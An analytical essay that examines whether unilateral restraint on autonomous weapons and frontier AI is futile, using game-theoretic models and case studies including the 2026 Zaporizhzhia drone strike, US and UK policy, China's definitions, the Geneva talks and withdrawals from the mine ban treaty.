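# Unilateral Restraint and the Spread of Dangerous AI Capabilities

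## The two arguments and what each would have to show

Unilateral restraint means that a state or company chooses not to build, use, sell or release something, without a matching commitment from its rivals. Governments have long faced this choice over weapons. Now they and the few companies that build the leading AI systems face it over artificial intelligence. The military dispute is mainly about lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The wider dispute is about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In both disputes, the fear is proliferation, the spread of a capability to more states, groups or individuals.

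Two arguments recur in these disputes. The futility argument is that restraint is pointless because others will build or supply the capability anyway. The acceptance argument is that opposing restrictions on advanced AI commits a person to accepting the spread of dangerous capabilities. People usually state each argument in a single sentence, which leaves out most of what it needs.

### The arguments as premises

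Written out, the futility argument looks like this:

1. The purpose of withholding a capability is to keep it out of other hands.
2. If we withhold it, others will build it or supply it anyway.
3. Withholding it costs us the advantage it would have given us.
4. So withholding has a cost and achieves nothing, and we should not do it.

Suppose the owner of a village shop considers no longer selling fireworks because teenagers let them off in the street. She decides to keep selling them because the petrol station down the road sells the same rockets, so the teenagers would go there and she would lose the trade. The petrol station is a substitute, meaning another source of the withheld thing that is good enough for the purpose. It also matters how soon a substitute becomes available. For a technology, this lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability from another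 source.

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, makes the argument for AI weapons. (He is an investor in many AI companies, so the essay is more useful as a statement of the argument than as evidence for it.) Components such as graphics chips, drone designs and open-source models are already widely distributed and easy to conceal, and Ferguson thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully control them, even if the major powers agreed to try. He adds that arms-control proposals require universal compliance, while reliable verification (checking that other parties are keeping their commitments) is "nearly impossible". Ferguson is arguing against treaties rather than unilateral restraint, but if agreed limits fail for these reasons, a limit that one side adopts alone can hardly do better at keeping the capability out of other hands.

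The acceptance argument needs one more step:

1. Without restrictions on advanced AI, dangerous capabilities will spread.
2. Restrictions would prevent that spread, or cut it substantially.
3. This person opposes the restrictions.
4. Whoever opposes a measure that would prevent an outcome accepts the outcome.
5. So this person accepts the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Premise 4 holds only for someone who believes premise 2 and knows of no other measure that would do the job. For example, a man votes against a lower speed limit outside a school, and his neighbour tells him he has accepted that a child will be run over. He may have, if he thinks the saved minutes are worth the danger. But the neighbour's conclusion doesn't follow if the man believes drivers would ignore the sign, or if he wants a pedestrian crossing instead. Even when the premise holds, "accepts" can mean that a person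 expects an outcome, tolerates it for the sake of something else, or welcomes it. The argument can establish at most that the person tolerates it.

Much of this dispute concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. To support the charge against someone who defends such a release, a critic has to show that it adds marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already do without it. If the marginal risk is close to nothing, the defender has accepted very little new risk. Claiming that marginal risk is low therefore amounts to claiming that withholding the model would be futile.

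The second premises of the two arguments conflict. Nobody can consistently say that a restriction would achieve nothing and that opposing it lets the danger spread. But a person can hold both views about different restrictions, because a law that binds every developer in the main producing countries might stop what one company's refusal cannot. So when somebody says that "restrictions" would or wouldn't work, it matters a good deal who would be bound by them.

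### Three claims that pass for one

In the lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) distinguished between standard objections to reform. The futility thesis holds that an attempt at change leaves everything as it was, and the perversity thesis holds that it produces the opposite of what was intended. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds both in the American debate over gun control, where opponents argue that legal limits would have "essentially no effect" on saving lives and also that they would increase violence. Hirschman remarked that it is difficult to argue both at once, so the two objections tend to come from different critics.

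He also described a more moderate objection, that a reform is feasible and even desirable in isolation but has unacceptable consequences. He thought this objection persuades fewer people because it requires a subjective comparison of very different benefits and drawbacks. A speaker who really objects to a reform's consequences therefore has a motive to claim that it would be futile, and people debating AI often conflate the two objections.

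Three quantities distinguish the two arguments. Let *b* be the probability that the rival builds the capability if the first state builds it, and *w* the probability that the rival builds it if the first state withholds. Let *d* be how long withholding delays the rival.

The boldest claim is that restraint changes nothing (*w* = *b* and *d* = 0), which even a one-year delay would refute.

A weaker claim is that restraint delays or reduces the spread but does not prevent it. In this case *w* is lower than *b*, or *d* is greater than zero, but *w* is still above zero. People who say "You can't stop it" usually mean only this. Ferguson's point that nobody will *fully* control the components is another example. The claim is often true, but it counts against restraint only if the purpose was to prevent the spread altogether.

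Then there is the claim that restraint has some effect, but too little to justify the disadvantage. Write *H* for the harm that the rival's capability would do, *V*(*d*) for the value of putting that harm off by *d*, and *C* for the cost of going without. If withholding never provokes a rival who would otherwise have stayed out, its expected benefit is

(*b* − *w*) × *H* + *w* × *V*(*d*)

and the claim is that this sum is smaller than *C*. Take invented numbers: *b* = 0.9, *w* = 0.7, and a delay of two years. "It changes nothing" is false. "It won't prevent them" is a fair summary, since the rival still builds seven times in ten. Neither remark settles what to do, because that depends on *H*, *V* and *C*, about which neither speaker has said a word.

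In this notation, Hirschman's perversity thesis is that *w* is higher than *b*, because the rival sees the other side's restraint as an opening and builds in response.

### Two games, and what each implies for restraint

Strategists usually derive *b* and *w* from a game in which two states each choose to build or to withhold. The best-known such game is the prisoner's dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation around 1950 (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). In the table, the first number in each cell is the first state's payoff and the second is the rival's.

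| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival withholds | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| First state withholds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First state builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival withholds, the first state gets 4 by building and 3 by withholding. If the rival builds, the first state gets 2 by building and 1 by withholding. Building is better whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had withheld. In this game *b* and *w* both equal 1. The claim that restraint changes nothing follows from these payoffs.

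Writers on military AI often use this table. Tsagas (2026), in *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI*, blames a prisoner's dilemma for the lack of agreed rules on autonomous weapons, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents a defence minister's choice about such weapons as the same dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a formula in which a state's security equals its own capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. A state that pauses alone therefore loses security. However, the formula alone does not produce a prisoner's dilemma. If a state that builds has a capability of 1 and a state that abstains has 0, each state scores 0 when both abstain and 1 minus the coefficient when both build. Mutual restraint is better only if the coefficient exceeds 1, or if the calculation separately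 counts the safety that both states give up by racing, as the paper's wider argument does.

The advice depends on whether a lone builder does better or worse than it would under mutual restraint. In the assurance game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the stag hunt, a lone builder does worse.

| Assurance game | Rival withholds | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| First state withholds | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
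| First state builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best reply to restraint is restraint, and the best reply to building is building. What the first state should do depends on *q*, the probability it gives to the rival's withholding:

- Withholding is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*.
- Building is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*.
- Withholding is at least as good when 1 + 3*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* ≥ ½.

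At *q* = 0.5 both choices are worth 2.5. At 0.7 withholding is worth 3.1 and building 2.7, while at 0.3 withholding is worth 1.9 and building 2.3. If a state that withholds alone gets 0 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to two-thirds, so a state that would suffer badly from withholding alone needs much more confidence before it withholds.

The futility argument must therefore show either that the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma or that they are in an assurance game with too little trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gains by building even if the first state abstains, and nothing the first state does will change that. In the assurance game, each side's trust in the other would have to be below the threshold, and neither side would believe the other's restraint when it saw it. If neither condition holds, a rival that sees credible restraint has a reason to match it,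 so *w* is lower than *b* and premise 2 fails.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) report in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that Washington and Beijing both worry that restraint would give the other an advantage. This fear does not show which game they are playing, because in both tables the state that withholds alone gets 1, the worst result. Which game it is depends on whether a state that builds alone ends up better off than it would under mutual restraint, and that depends largely on how dangerous the capability is to its owner.

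*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how danger can change whether firms race to develop AI. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. At intermediate risk, racing and holding back to a safe pace are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game. At high risk, holding back is the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

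*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states directly. It is a preprint on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and varies how bad each state considers that catastrophe to be. Both states race when they are nearly level and neither considers catastrophe bad enough. As their aversion to catastrophe rises, a game of trust can appear, and beyond that both prefer to pause. In a further case the leader does best to pause even though the laggard races on, because its lead still gives it a good chance of winning and it fears the catastrophe more. This case is a problem for the futility argument that neither table above can show, because the rival builds anyway, as premise 2 says, and restraint is still the leader's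 better choice.

Some rivals may not want mutual restraint at all. In what game theorists call *deadlock*, both sides prefer building together to withholding together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this ordering in each single round, where two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. Over the whole race, safe play by both is worth 59 to each player, and unsafe play by both is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore worth more once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent. Below that level, neither side needs the futility argument to justify building, because both prefer mutual building to mutual restraint.

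In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute both the probabilities and the payoffs in the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But by the Stanford Encyclopedia's definitions, the result is a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which racing still does at least as well as restraint whatever the rival does. The game becomes one of assurance only if the payoff for racing alone falls below that for mutual restraint.

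Their better argument concerns *b* and *w*. They say a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, so a state that refrains makes the rival substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race regardless, because they think no real rival is. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, withholding is worth 3 − 2*w* and building is worth 4 − 2*b*, so withholding is better only if it lowers the rival's probability of building by more than 50 percentage points. That is a large effect, and a rival who truly had those payoffs and played only once would build whatever the state did. In the assurance game, a smaller effect is enough. If the rival is sure to build when the state builds, withholding is worthwhile as long as the rival also withholds at least one time in three.

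This kind of influence depends on what the rival can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap between building a capability in private and revealing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before the other side responds. Nuclear inspectors could tell a banned missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no comparable physical test for AI systems. A rival may also doubt the other side's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that must convince its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to override the rival's sovereignty, since a rival that fears this may attack first.

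### Four questions for any case

Payoffs are hard to observe, and governments have reasons to misreport them. The record of an act of restraint is easier to examine. Four questions about that record help identify the evidence relevant to the two arguments.

1. **What was withheld?** A state may give up a whole class of weapon, or a company may refuse one customer or one use. A substitute for part of a capability does not replace all of it.
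2. **Who had a substitute?** The futility argument needs a named source that was good enough for the purpose and willing to supply it.
3. **How soon?** The answer is the lag, and the part of it that restraint added is *d*. Its worth depends on what anyone did with the time.
4. **What else did the restraint change?** It may have moved the rival's own plans, in either direction. It may also have cost the abstainer money, influence or security, or made a later agreement easier to reach.

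## Governments and lethal autonomous weapons

Some autonomous weapons are more than forty years old, though people who argue about lethal autonomous weapons often speak of them as a future invention that a government could still decline to introduce. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on these weapons under President Biden. He told the podcast host Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Knowing what a government would give up by abstaining helps in judging whether its abstention would stop the others.

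### From ship guns to drones that finish the attack

Horowitz gives the 1980s example of the Phalanx, a large rotating gun that defends a warship against missiles. When too many missiles approach at once, an operator switches on a rule-based algorithm, and the gun then selects and hits incoming threats by itself. Although it doesn't resemble a robot soldier, the Phalanx fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

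Fire-and-forget missiles come close to meeting the definition. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is in some area launches a missile towards it. After a certain distance, the missile's seeker switches on, detects a radar and guides the missile into it. Horowitz classes these missiles as semi-autonomous but points out that nobody supervises them after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school.

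The war in Ukraine added drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Many Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming kept cutting the radio link. One answer was to connect pilot and drone by kilometres of fibre-optic cable, but somebody can cut a cable. Another was to give the drone enough software to fly the last stretch alone, which Horowitz calls last-mile autonomy. In outline, it works like this:

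1. Before the flight, engineers train a vision model on thousands of pictures until it can recognise a few kinds of object, such as a military truck. They load the model onto a small computer inside the drone.
2. A pilot flies the drone by radio and picks a target on the screen.
3. The software marks the target in the picture and finds the same object again in each new frame from the camera.
4. In the last kilometre or so, jamming cuts the link. The pilot's screen goes blank, but the camera and the computer are both on the drone and don't need the link.
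5. The computer measures how far the target has drifted from the centre of the picture and corrects the drone's course to bring it back. It repeats this many times a second until the drone hits.

In this version a person has chosen the target, and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it. Many earlier uses of AI in Russian and Ukrainian drones worked this way, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. If the pilot instead skips step 2, sends the drone to an area, and lets the vision model search for anything that matches its list of permitted targets, the drone is a fully autonomous weapon. Horowitz describes a munition that checks one image after another for a Russian tank and attacks when it finds one. The airframe, camera and computer can be identical in both versions, so an inspector who examined the drone from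 outside could not tell which one it was. Fujimoto and Benz's point about the lack of a physical test for AI systems applies especially strongly here.

The parts are cheap because a model that only has to pick out tanks or fuel tanks needs far less computing power than a chatbot. Russian drones recovered in Ukraine carried the Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells to students, programmers and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. Russia's V2U drone combines it with an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and many Chinese parts, including the motors and batteries, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The V2U also navigates without satellites by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

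Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that it is available through resale markets. This is a small case of withholding in which the substitute was the same product from a different seller.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually run in data centres, so a weapon that relied on one would need a data link. But autonomous weapons are most useful where there is no link. Horowitz concludes that a model that works only through the cloud can't power an autonomous weapon, though it can help to plan operations. He doubts that language models are ready even if they could run on board, because nobody has settled how to test them for a use in which errors kill people. These limits are relevant to Anthropic's refusal to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms.

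Horowitz's argument, however, depends on treating the drone as the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Such software could run in a data centre and send orders over whatever links still worked, so a cloud-hosted model could be part of an autonomous weapon under this wider definition. Horowitz's argument rules out only using such a model to fly a drone through jamming.

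### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It struck the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men in their forties. On 24 August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the people who had examined the wreckage believed that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, but that software on board had chosen the exact target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first of their kind that Ukraine has documented.

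The evidence is good but indirect. The American reporters saw two Russian drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and both contained a Jetson Orin. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the reporters' photograph was its product. The drones also lacked antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita points out that this proves little by itself, because a drone without them might be flying a preprogrammed route. The software is stronger evidence. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), it was unencrypted, so investigators could read it. They found stored pictures of the terrain and code that, in the experts' view, showed the system had learned to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks.

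This evidence supports the claim that Russia is experimenting with drones that choose their own targets. It is weaker evidence of what happened in the last seconds of this flight. The intact drones came from other attacks, the investigators belong to a country at war with Russia, and they inferred that the propane tanks were the target from what the software could recognise. The drone also missed. Bondar told The New York Times that, if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system. She called the Nvidia module the best evidence of Russian experiments with autonomous AI.

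Her own paper shows how unclear the terms are. She and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first phrase may set a higher standard, which would also require a drone to plan its own route and decide how to strike. Horowitz complains, with reason, that nobody knows what "fully autonomous" means.

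Ukrainian electronic warfare disrupts satellite navigation and radio control, but a drone that needs neither can still reach its target. Russia would have this reason to build such drones whatever Britain or the United States decided about their own. For the futility argument, this motive matters more than the exact label given to the drones.

### American policy allows these weapons

The United States neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve every shot, though many people believe it does at least one of these. Its policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls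 for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A commander can exercise that judgment before launch. Suppose an officer knows what a munition can recognise, has good reason to think only enemy tanks are in the area, and releases it for twenty minutes. Nobody approves each hit, but the officer has decided to use force and is accountable for it. When the 2023 revision came out, Horowitz told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". According to the site's account of a briefing, he also explained that the directive does not cover early scientific and technological work.

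The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. According to the policy database AGORA's entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, it also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. Commanders must also follow the law of war, which would bind them even without the directive. Horowitz thinks that this law, with its rules on telling combatants from civilians and on proportionate force, does more than the directive to keep humans involved.

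In 2026 the American government pushed for more autonomy. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It does not call for a ban or require the Pentagon to abolish human judgment. The deadline passed in early September without any widely reported announcement of a new text.

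The memorandum opens with a complaint that competitors kept developing autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight while American bureaucracy slowed adoption. A new American targeting doctrine reportedly uses the same reasoning. Mail.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах*, a second-hand Russian account, reports that the doctrine accepts that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. It also reports that a Pentagon official said current technology does not select and strike targets by itself. If the report is accurate, his statement seems to overlook the Phalanx, a naval defense gun that can select and fire on targets automatically.

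CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with 225 million dollars and that the budget request for the 2027 fiscal year was roughly 54 billion. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as arguing that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had already "enabled the proliferation of low-cost, high-precision strike". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the command may meet resistance in Congress.

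The United States has not tested what happens when it withholds these weapons, so Russian drones do not prove that restraint fails. Russia's programme is evidence about *b*, how likely a rival is to build when the first state builds too. The futility argument depends on *w*, how likely a rival is to build when the first state withholds. The evidence about *w* is only indirect, such as Russia's need to get past jamming.

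### Britain reconsiders

Britain has come closer to renouncing fully autonomous weapons. Its Ministry of Defence still said in 2026 that it had "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. But the policy behind this statement, set out in a 2022 paper, requires only that human involvement be appropriate to the context when weapons identify, select and attack targets. "Appropriate" could mean almost anything, as TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* notes.

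In February 2026, Britain's Ministry of Defence began to review its rules on autonomous systems because it considered them outdated. By June, officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that one official told the Financial Times that Britain's enemies would not care whether a human was involved. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing the human from the decision, while the government repeated that it did not intend to develop weapons that kill without human control.

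The official may well be right about the adversaries, but Britain did not adopt the requirement in the hope that Russia would copy it. Whether or not the other side has such a rule, a human who chooses the target can be expected to notice if it is an ambulance, and can face a court if he fires anyway. The remark would count against the requirement if having a human choose each target made British forces lose engagements they would otherwise win. That could happen under heavy jamming, since a drone that needs approval to fire is useless if it cannot receive it. The case for dropping the rule is strongest where communications fail, and much weaker for a weapon with a working link and time to use it.

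In May 2026, a Ukrainian drone mistakenly hit an oil facility in Latvia, a friendly country. The cause remains uncertain, but Russian jamming may have confused an autonomous system. A state that removes human control has to consider the risk of accidentally hitting friendly countries as well as the enemy's advantage.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government strengthened its AI ambitions in the autumn. It has still kept the older language on human involvement. After the Geneva conference in November, the defence industry minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must still have human involvement appropriate to the context. He also said that Britain would seek to use autonomous weapons responsibly because they reduce risks to personnel and help forces where the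 enemy contests access, UA.News reports in *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

### What Russia and China would give up

Russia opposes a binding treaty. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German report, it was unwilling to commit itself in advance at the 2021 conference on the subject. It took the same position in 2026 and has given no sign that it would match a British or American promise to abstain.

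China's position sounds more favourable. In 2018 its delegation in Geneva supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. In a working paper of 2022 it then divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- The weapon carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or has control during the whole of its task.
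- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns through contact with its surroundings and can develop beyond what humans expected.

If a weapon must meet every criterion to be banned, China's definition of unacceptable weapons excludes nearly everything that armies want. A Phalanx would not qualify, because a sailor can switch it off. If the investigators are right, the drones over Zaporizhzhia looked for particular objects, so they did not attack regardless of target, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that they learned in flight. A manufacturer could exempt almost any weapon by adding an abort command. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons while giving up almost no military capability, and a state that adopted the same position would also give up very little.

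Two governments can both say they oppose "fully autonomous weapons" while one means a drone that chooses which tank to attack and the other means a machine that nobody can turn off and that teaches itself new tasks. Their commitments match only if they cover the same weapons. A claim that a rival is or is not willing to accept limits is therefore hard to assess without knowing which weapons the rival means.

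### Limits that leave the weapon in service

Giving up all autonomous weapons would mean losing ship defences that most people regard as useful, and few governments with a navy would consider it. The serious proposals are narrower. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that directly target people. It would restrict the development and use of the rest, as A News reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under such a rule, a navy could still shoot down missiles automatically, and an army could probably keep munitions that seek out tanks, within limits on where and how it used them.

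The futility argument is much weaker against rules of this kind. Its third premise was that a state that withholds a capability loses the advantage it would have given. A state that keeps its anti-missile guns and anti-tank drones, and gives up only software that hunts individual people, loses only part of that advantage. The first premise, that the purpose of restraint is to keep the weapon out of other hands, doesn't fit these rules at all. A testing requirement exists so that the weapon hits what it is supposed to hit. Testing British drones makes the British soldiers near them safer even if Russia doesn't test its own.

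Horowitz argues that autonomous weapons are less frightening than people suppose, because commanders and operators depend on their weapons for their lives and so want reliable ones. This incentive also implies that a military gives up less by testing thoroughly than by accepting a ban, since much of the testing serves its own purposes.

Written principles don't guarantee compliance, though. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects, including some for identifying targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according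 to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps, so the survey doesn't show that untested weapons are reaching soldiers. Russia did not cause the vacancies, however, and the United States could fill them without any other country's agreement.

Horowitz finds the ethical case against autonomy unpersuasive if the machine hits its intended target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old and a human commander remains accountable. On that view, a ban on targeting people could lead to more civilian deaths if the permitted alternative is less accurate. Whether it would depends on how well the software distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which is much harder than finding a tank. The law also treats a soldier who is surrendering very differently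 from one who is reloading, though the two may look alike to a camera.

Bondar and Mande of CSIS raise a different worry, that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement. This is a good argument against refusing to experiment but a poor one against limits on use. They themselves propose that American forces gain experience through their own training and exercises, in environments the United States controls.

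Limits on what autonomous weapons may target are hard to verify. A list of permitted targets is a computer file that its owner can change overnight. Investigators learned what the Russian drones could recognise because somebody had left the software unencrypted. Captured wreckage might sometimes show that a state had broken a rule against targeting people, but only after the attack, and only if the state was careless. A limit that depends on catching violations would therefore be fragile. Verification matters less for rules that a state follows for its own benefit, such as testing, than for rules it follows only if others do.

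### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed common limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as booby traps and lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. In 2019 the parties endorsed the principles that the law of war applies to all weapon systems and that humans remain responsible for their use. At the December 2021 review conference, they could not agree on more and sent the subject back to a group of government experts. The United States preferred a nonbinding text.

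The parties later asked the experts to work out the elements of an instrument without deciding its legal form in advance. The group's September 2026 report went to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. In October, 163 states had supported a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal talks on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

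The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after delegates had spent much of the night arguing over a few words. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that diplomats told the press Russian objections to procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions earlier in the week. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the final text refers to "developing" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be that of a binding protocol, although nobody has promised one.

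Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. InfoCom reported that a diplomat from a country that wants new law found it "disappointing, but it could have been much worse". Until November the group had been collecting elements for an instrument without any agreement to write one. The diplomat's assessment seems about right, because the group now has a task and a deadline, but two of the most important producers still oppose being bound.

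The result also bears on whether the major powers are in a prisoner's dilemma, which Tsagas blames for the lack of rules. Two states in that position would gladly sign a treaty that reliably bound them both, but the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding text. They may doubt that anyone could enforce it, which would fit a prisoner's dilemma with poor verification. Or they may prefer a world in which everybody has these weapons to one in which nobody does, which game theorists call deadlock. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and better inspection would help only if it is the first.

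### What happened to the landmine ban

Without consensus, a group of willing states can still write a treaty elsewhere and put pressure on those that stay out. Campaigners suggested this after the 2021 failure, and Stern noted that the method had largely worked for anti-personnel mines. The 1997 mine treaty forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer them. More than 160 states joined, though Russia, China and the United States did not.

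Five of Russia's neighbours then left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the growing military threat from Russia. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced in March 2025 that they would withdraw, and Finland followed in April. The treaty ceased to bind the three Baltic states in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines, which its withdrawal allows it to replace.

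Although most of the world had made the same promise, the five governments' restraint was effectively unilateral towards Russia, the one country they feared. Russia had no obligation to match them and used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. Their example supports the claim that restraint is hard to sustain when a dangerous neighbour is not bound.

The restraint may still have had value, even though these countries later withdrew. Russia was outside the treaty when each of them joined and throughout their membership. Having an unbound neighbour made withdrawal more likely, but for a long time it did not prevent membership. The countries left after their estimate of the danger of invasion changed. Norway, which also borders Russia, has remained a member. The treaty also led other members to destroy tens of millions of mines, which soldiers or thieves can no longer take from storage.

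Finland has to manufacture mines before it can use them again. A government that tests target-selection software but keeps it out of service could reverse its decision much faster, perhaps by updating drones it already owns. This makes abstention less risky for the government, because it would not be helpless for years if a rival attacked, but also less convincing to the rival, who knows how quickly the abstention could end.

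### How much of the futility claim survives

The strongest version of the futility claim is close to true for Russia and the simple drones now in use. Russia needs drones that keep working under jamming, can buy the computers for them through resellers, and has begun to use such drones. If Britain or the United States had renounced them in 2025, it is hard to see how that would have affected Russia's production of the V2U. In the notation of the first section, *w* is probably near 1 for Russia, and the delay *d* near zero. American limits on exports of armed drones are a different case, because the government controls a complete aircraft that a buyer may not be able to assemble from off-the-shelf parts.

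The claim goes beyond the evidence if it is meant to cover every state and every autonomous weapon. No leading military power has given up autonomous weapons, so nobody has observed how its rivals would respond. States that are not at war have less reason to hurry, and many of them have voted for a treaty. A weapon that can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian is also much harder to build than a drone that recognises a propane tank, and the price of a Jetson Orin is a poor guide to how soon others could have such a weapon.

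The weaker claim, that one government's abstention would not prevent the spread of these weapons, has good support. Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on what the government gives up. An army that expects to fight under heavy jamming would seriously weaken itself by renouncing autonomy in the final stage of an attack altogether, and it could not expect Russia to follow. It would weaken itself much less by testing its drones properly and preventing them from seeking out people to attack, and most of the benefits would not depend on what Russia did.

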